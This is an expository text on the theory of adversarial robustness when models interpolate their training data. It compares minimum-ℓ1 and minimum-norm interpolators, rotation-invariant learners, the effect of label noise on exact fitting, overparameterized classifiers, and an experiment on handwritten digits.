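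With more examples, luck matters much less. *Simple Bounds for Recovering Low-complexity Models* (Candès and Recht, 2011) gives a short proof, which is simplest when θ* = (1, 0, …, 0). Let c₁, …, c_d be the columns of the matrix of training inputs. Summing the training inputs, weighted by the entries of c₁/‖c₁‖², gives a vector w whose first entry is 1 and whose other entries are ⟨c₁, cⱼ⟩/‖c₁‖². For Gaussian inputs, these other entries are close to normal, with standard deviation 1/√n.

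Any other exact fit has the form θ* + h, where h is orthogonal to every training input and therefore to w. So h₁ = −Σⱼ wⱼhⱼ, where the sum runs over the other coordinates. If every |wⱼ| in that sum is below 1, then |h₁| is smaller than Σⱼ|hⱼ|. Adding h to θ* can reduce the magnitude of the first entry by at most |h₁|, but it adds Σⱼ|hⱼ| elsewhere, so every other exact fit has a larger ℓ1 norm than θ*.

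The largest of the d − 1 entries |wⱼ| is typically about √((2 log d)/n), which is below 1 once n exceeds 2 log d, or about 18 samples for d = 8,000. In general, if θ* has s nonzero entries, Candès and Recht prove that the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator equals θ* with high probability when n is at least 2βs log d + s for some β > 1. For d = 8,000, their bound on the probability of failure is below 0.0002 when s = 1 and n = 100, and below 0.0001 when s = 20 and n = 1,000.

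With those 100 samples, γ is 80. At ε = 0.4, the minimum-norm interpolator has a robust risk of about 1.06, which is worse than always predicting zero. The minimum-ℓ1 interpolator also fits the labels exactly, but its robust risk is zero.

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, had already shown that a linear program can reconstruct sparse and nearly sparse vectors from a small number of random measurements. *Sparse reconstruction by convex relaxation* describes exact recovery geometrically. The directions that leave the fit unchanged form a random subspace, and recovery succeeds if that subspace misses the cone of directions that lead from θ* into the ℓ1 ball. A Euclidean ball has no corner at θ*, so moving in some direction nearly always shortens the vector without changing the fit.

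*Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements* shows that a 2014 bound of about 2s log(d/s) samples is enough for approximate recovery of a vector with s nonzero entries among d, even from noisy labels. For 20 nonzero entries among 8,000, that is about 240 samples. In classification, Vilucchio and colleagues note that a sparse or discrete θ* can also become exactly recoverable above a critical ratio of samples to parameters.

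The ℓ1 rule works because it matches θ*. With Gaussian inputs, the minimum-ℓ1 interpolator has at most n nonzero entries, so it cannot equal a θ* with more than n.

### The exact fit available without such knowledge

A learner who knows nothing about the direction of θ* has no reason to favour one coordinate over another, or over any mixture of them. In *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024) study rotation invariant methods, whose predictions stay the same when all the training inputs and the test input are rotated together. Ridge regression and gradient descent from zero are rotation invariant. So is gradient descent on any neural network with a fully connected input layer, provided the distribution of its initial weights has no preferred direction.

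In the linear model, this property leaves only one exact fit, the minimum-norm interpolator. A rotation that fixes every training input and turns only the directions orthogonal to them leaves the training data unchanged, so it must also leave the estimate unchanged. But such a rotation could turn any component of the estimate orthogonal to the inputs, so the estimate has no such component. It therefore lies in the span of the inputs, which contains only one exact fit. A randomized method could add a component in a random direction, but this does not help on average.

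A rotation-invariant linear method that fits the labels exactly must therefore choose the minimum-norm interpolator. A slightly shorter vector has a lower robust risk at every ε > 0, so the exact fit is never this method's most robust option. If θ* is equally likely to point in any direction, the same holds on average for every method that outputs a linear model.

Rotation-invariant methods do poorly when θ* is sparse. In one standard problem, the inputs are d orthogonal vectors with entries ±1, and the target is one of the coordinates. Warmuth and colleagues recall that after n noiseless examples, every rotation-invariant method has an error of at least 1 − n/d. This bound equals the standard risk of the minimum-norm interpolator in the Gaussian model, 1 − 1/γ.

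A small change to the parameterization avoids this bound. Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid (2020), in *A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network*, replace each weight θⱼ with a product uⱼvⱼ and train both factors by gradient descent. The model is still linear in its inputs, but large weights change faster than small ones, which favours sparse solutions. The model's expected error depends on the number of features d only through log d.

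Giving up rotation invariance does not guarantee an improvement. With noisy labels and more samples than parameters, the 2024 analysis found that Adagrad and Adam follow paths that bend away from sparse targets and fit the noise before the signal. Noise also makes rotation-invariant methods perform worse than simple alternatives even when n exceeds d, whereas linear regression on noiseless labels recovers θ* once n reaches d. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves a similar gap for logistic regression when each label is drawn at random from the true class probabilities.

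### What exact fitting costs when labels are noisy

Peng and Yang bound the robust risk of every exact fit, so their result does not depend on which one is chosen. The true function f* can be any function of smoothness β on the d-dimensional unit cube, and d stays fixed as n grows. Their adversarial risk is the expected value of the largest squared difference between f̂(x′) and f*(x) over all points x′ within ε of the test input x. These perturbations are inconsistent because the target stays at f*(x) even if f*(x′) is different.

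Without any requirement to fit the data, the best achievable worst-case risk is of order

ε^(2·min(1, β)) + n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

The first term comes from the attack and the second from having limited data. Now require the estimate to come within a gap g of every training label, where g = 0 is an exact fit. This adds a third term, the average over x of

E max (|ξᵢ| − g)²,

where ξᵢ is the error in the i-th training label. The maximum runs over the training points within ε of x, and errors smaller than g count as zero.

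The proof takes f* to be zero everywhere. The labels then consist entirely of errors, and a model that fits them exactly must reproduce each error at its training point. An attacker only has to move the test input to whichever training point within reach has the largest error.

Peng and Yang also construct interpolators that do no worse than this bound, up to constant factors. They start from a good estimator and change its value only at the training points, or in tiny neighbourhoods around them. A random test input almost never lands there, so the standard risk barely changes, but an attacker can find these places. With exact labels, the third term is zero and the same construction fits the data exactly and achieves the rate above, so their theory gives no reason to avoid exact fitting in that case.

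The damage from noise depends on the gap g and on the number of training points within reach, which is of order nεᵈ. If g is at least a large enough multiple of √(log n), it covers even the largest label errors and the extra term is negligible. If g is at most a constant multiple of the noise level, the extra term is of order nεᵈ while nεᵈ is small. If nεᵈ stays above a constant as n grows, the worst-case risk does not tend to zero. When nεᵈ exceeds a large enough multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nεᵈ), and predicting zero everywhere does better.

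At a fixed ε, more data put more noisy labels within the attacker's reach, so a larger training set can make an interpolator less robust. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. Adding dimensions has the opposite effect because it spreads the points out. The critical attack size is of order n^(−1/d). Ignoring constants, for n = 1,000 this is 0.001 in one dimension and 0.5 in ten.

Their simulations use a single input, uniform on [−2, 2], and label noise of variance 0.5. The table gives median losses over 100 repetitions for f*(x) = x³ − x and n = 80.

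| Method | Fit to the training labels | Loss without attack | Loss at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | Not forced | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, moved towards the labels | Within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
| Same, moved closer | Within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with a singular kernel | Exact | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour | Exact | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer network | Exact | 0.823 | 2.639 |

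The first three methods differ only at the training points, so their losses without an attack are identical. Under attack, the second and third methods therefore have higher losses than the first only because they fit the labels more closely. The last two methods predict poorly even without an attack, so they are weaker evidence about exact fitting.

The singular-kernel interpolator shows the curse of sample size for f*(x) = x + cos(3x) at ε = 0.1. Increasing n from 80 to 300 raised its loss from 1.233 to 2.246, while the loss of the ordinary local polynomial fell from 0.191 to 0.121.

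On real data, Peng and Yang used a network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel economy of cars, training on 300 cars and testing on 92. With weight and horsepower as the only inputs, continuing training from epoch 30 to epoch 1,000 raised the standard error from 0.595 to 0.681 and the adversarial error at ε = 0.1 from 1.313 to 3.042. The adversarial error grew less with all the predictors, which they attribute to the higher dimension. But the extra predictors also explain more of the differences between cars, leaving less unexplained variation for an exact fit to reproduce. The comparison does not separate the two effects.

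### Two different causes

The damage that Peng and Yang prove comes from label errors and occurs with every interpolator. When the labels carry no noise, the damage comes instead from the directions that the data leave undetermined, and a good enough interpolator avoids it completely.

The linear model can show both kinds of damage. With noisy labels, θ* no longer fits the data exactly, and the nearest interpolator is at a squared distance of about σ²/(γ − 1) from it. No interpolator has a lower standard risk. At σ² = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, its robust risk is about 0.36 at γ = 2 and 0.05 at γ = 8, so the unavoidable damage shrinks as γ grows. Without noise, the gap in robust risk between the minimum-norm interpolator and the best ridge estimate grows over the same range, from 0.020 to 0.091.

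More data can also make the minimum-norm interpolator less robust when labels are exact, but for a different reason. At ε = 0.4 its robust risk peaks near γ = 13, so with d fixed, the risk rises with n until n reaches about d/13. The estimate's norm grows as it captures more of θ*, and up to that point the component orthogonal to θ* adds more to the robust risk than alignment with θ* removes.

### More parameters without an exact fit

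Exact fits are possible because a model has many parameters, so the number of parameters might be what harms robustness. Vilucchio and colleagues test this in a classifier where the number of parameters can change while the true rule stays the same. The label depends on a hidden vector z with k coordinates, and the learner sees d noisy features of z. If d is larger than k, the first k features are noisy copies of the hidden coordinates and the rest are pure noise. In the high-dimensional limit, models of this kind behave like two-layer networks with fixed random weights in the first layer.

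The attacker perturbs z without changing its true score. It therefore cannot exploit any weight the classifier puts on the pure-noise features, much like weight on the artificial features in the account of ridge regression. Vilucchio and colleagues train the classifier adversarially and tune both the ridge penalty and the size of the training attacks.

Over the moderate range of d/n plotted, adding features lowers the consistent robust error, which counts all mistakes under a consistent attack. It slightly raises the consistent boundary error, which counts only the mistakes that the attack causes. So a model with more parameters can make fewer total mistakes under attack even though attacks overturn more of its correct predictions. The same pattern appeared when a trained two-layer network replaced the linear classifier on the same synthetic data.

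Both trends reverse when d/n becomes extremely large and n/k stays fixed. The consistent robust error then rises and the boundary error falls, though the classifier does not become more robust. Its alignment with the true rule tends to zero, so its predictions approach random guessing, which leaves fewer correct predictions near the decision boundary for an attack to overturn. The expansions of Vilucchio and colleagues imply that when the rescaled attack size is 1, the fall in boundary error offsets about 39% of the rise in standard error.

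These results concern the number of parameters in well-tuned models, not the effect of fitting labels exactly. More training data lowered all three error rates, with no sign of a curse of sample size. The best number of features depended on the amount of data. Having enough parameters to interpolate is therefore not harmful in itself, and may help if the penalty is well chosen.

### The experiment with handwritten digits

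Donhauser and colleagues' evidence that noiseless overfitting extends beyond linear models comes from their experiment on images of the digits 1 and 3. They removed the images that networks were slow to fit, then trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units on 2,000 images. They used ordinary stochastic gradient descent, without adversarial examples, and cut the learning rate to a tenth after 300 epochs.

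To measure robust accuracy, they attacked each test image with ten gradient steps and a limit on how much each pixel could change. They call the gap between the best and the final robust accuracy significant. The best accuracy can never be lower than the final one, so random fluctuation alone would produce some gap, and the size of the gap matters more than its existence.

One would expect this result if the linear findings carried over to the networks. The networks could fit the training set, its labels were probably almost all correct, and stopping early still helped. If the networks' input layers were fully connected and started from Gaussian weights, their training was also rotation invariant, like gradient descent in the linear model.

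But the experiment does not identify the mechanism. In linear regression, an attacker exploits the component of the estimate orthogonal to θ*, and stopping early shortens that component. Images of digits have no known θ*, so nobody can split the network into parts that do and do not match the true rule. Shrinking the network's output would not by itself explain the gap, because multiplying a classifier's output by a positive constant leaves its predictions unchanged. Something else about the learned function, such as the shape of its decision boundary, must have changed during training, and the experiment did not measure it.

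The filter may not have removed all the label noise, because an image that networks fit quickly can still have an ambiguous label. It may also have removed unusual digits that were correctly labelled. The attacks were small, but they were not constrained to be consistent. A ten-step attack may also miss the worst perturbation, so the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, and that bound may be looser at some stages of training than at others.

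Donhauser and colleagues do not claim that their theorems cover such networks. Their proofs rely on an exact formula for the worst perturbation, which nonlinear models generally lack. A closer test would be to train networks on synthetic data labeled by a known function, so that the experimenter controls both the noise and the consistency of each attack.
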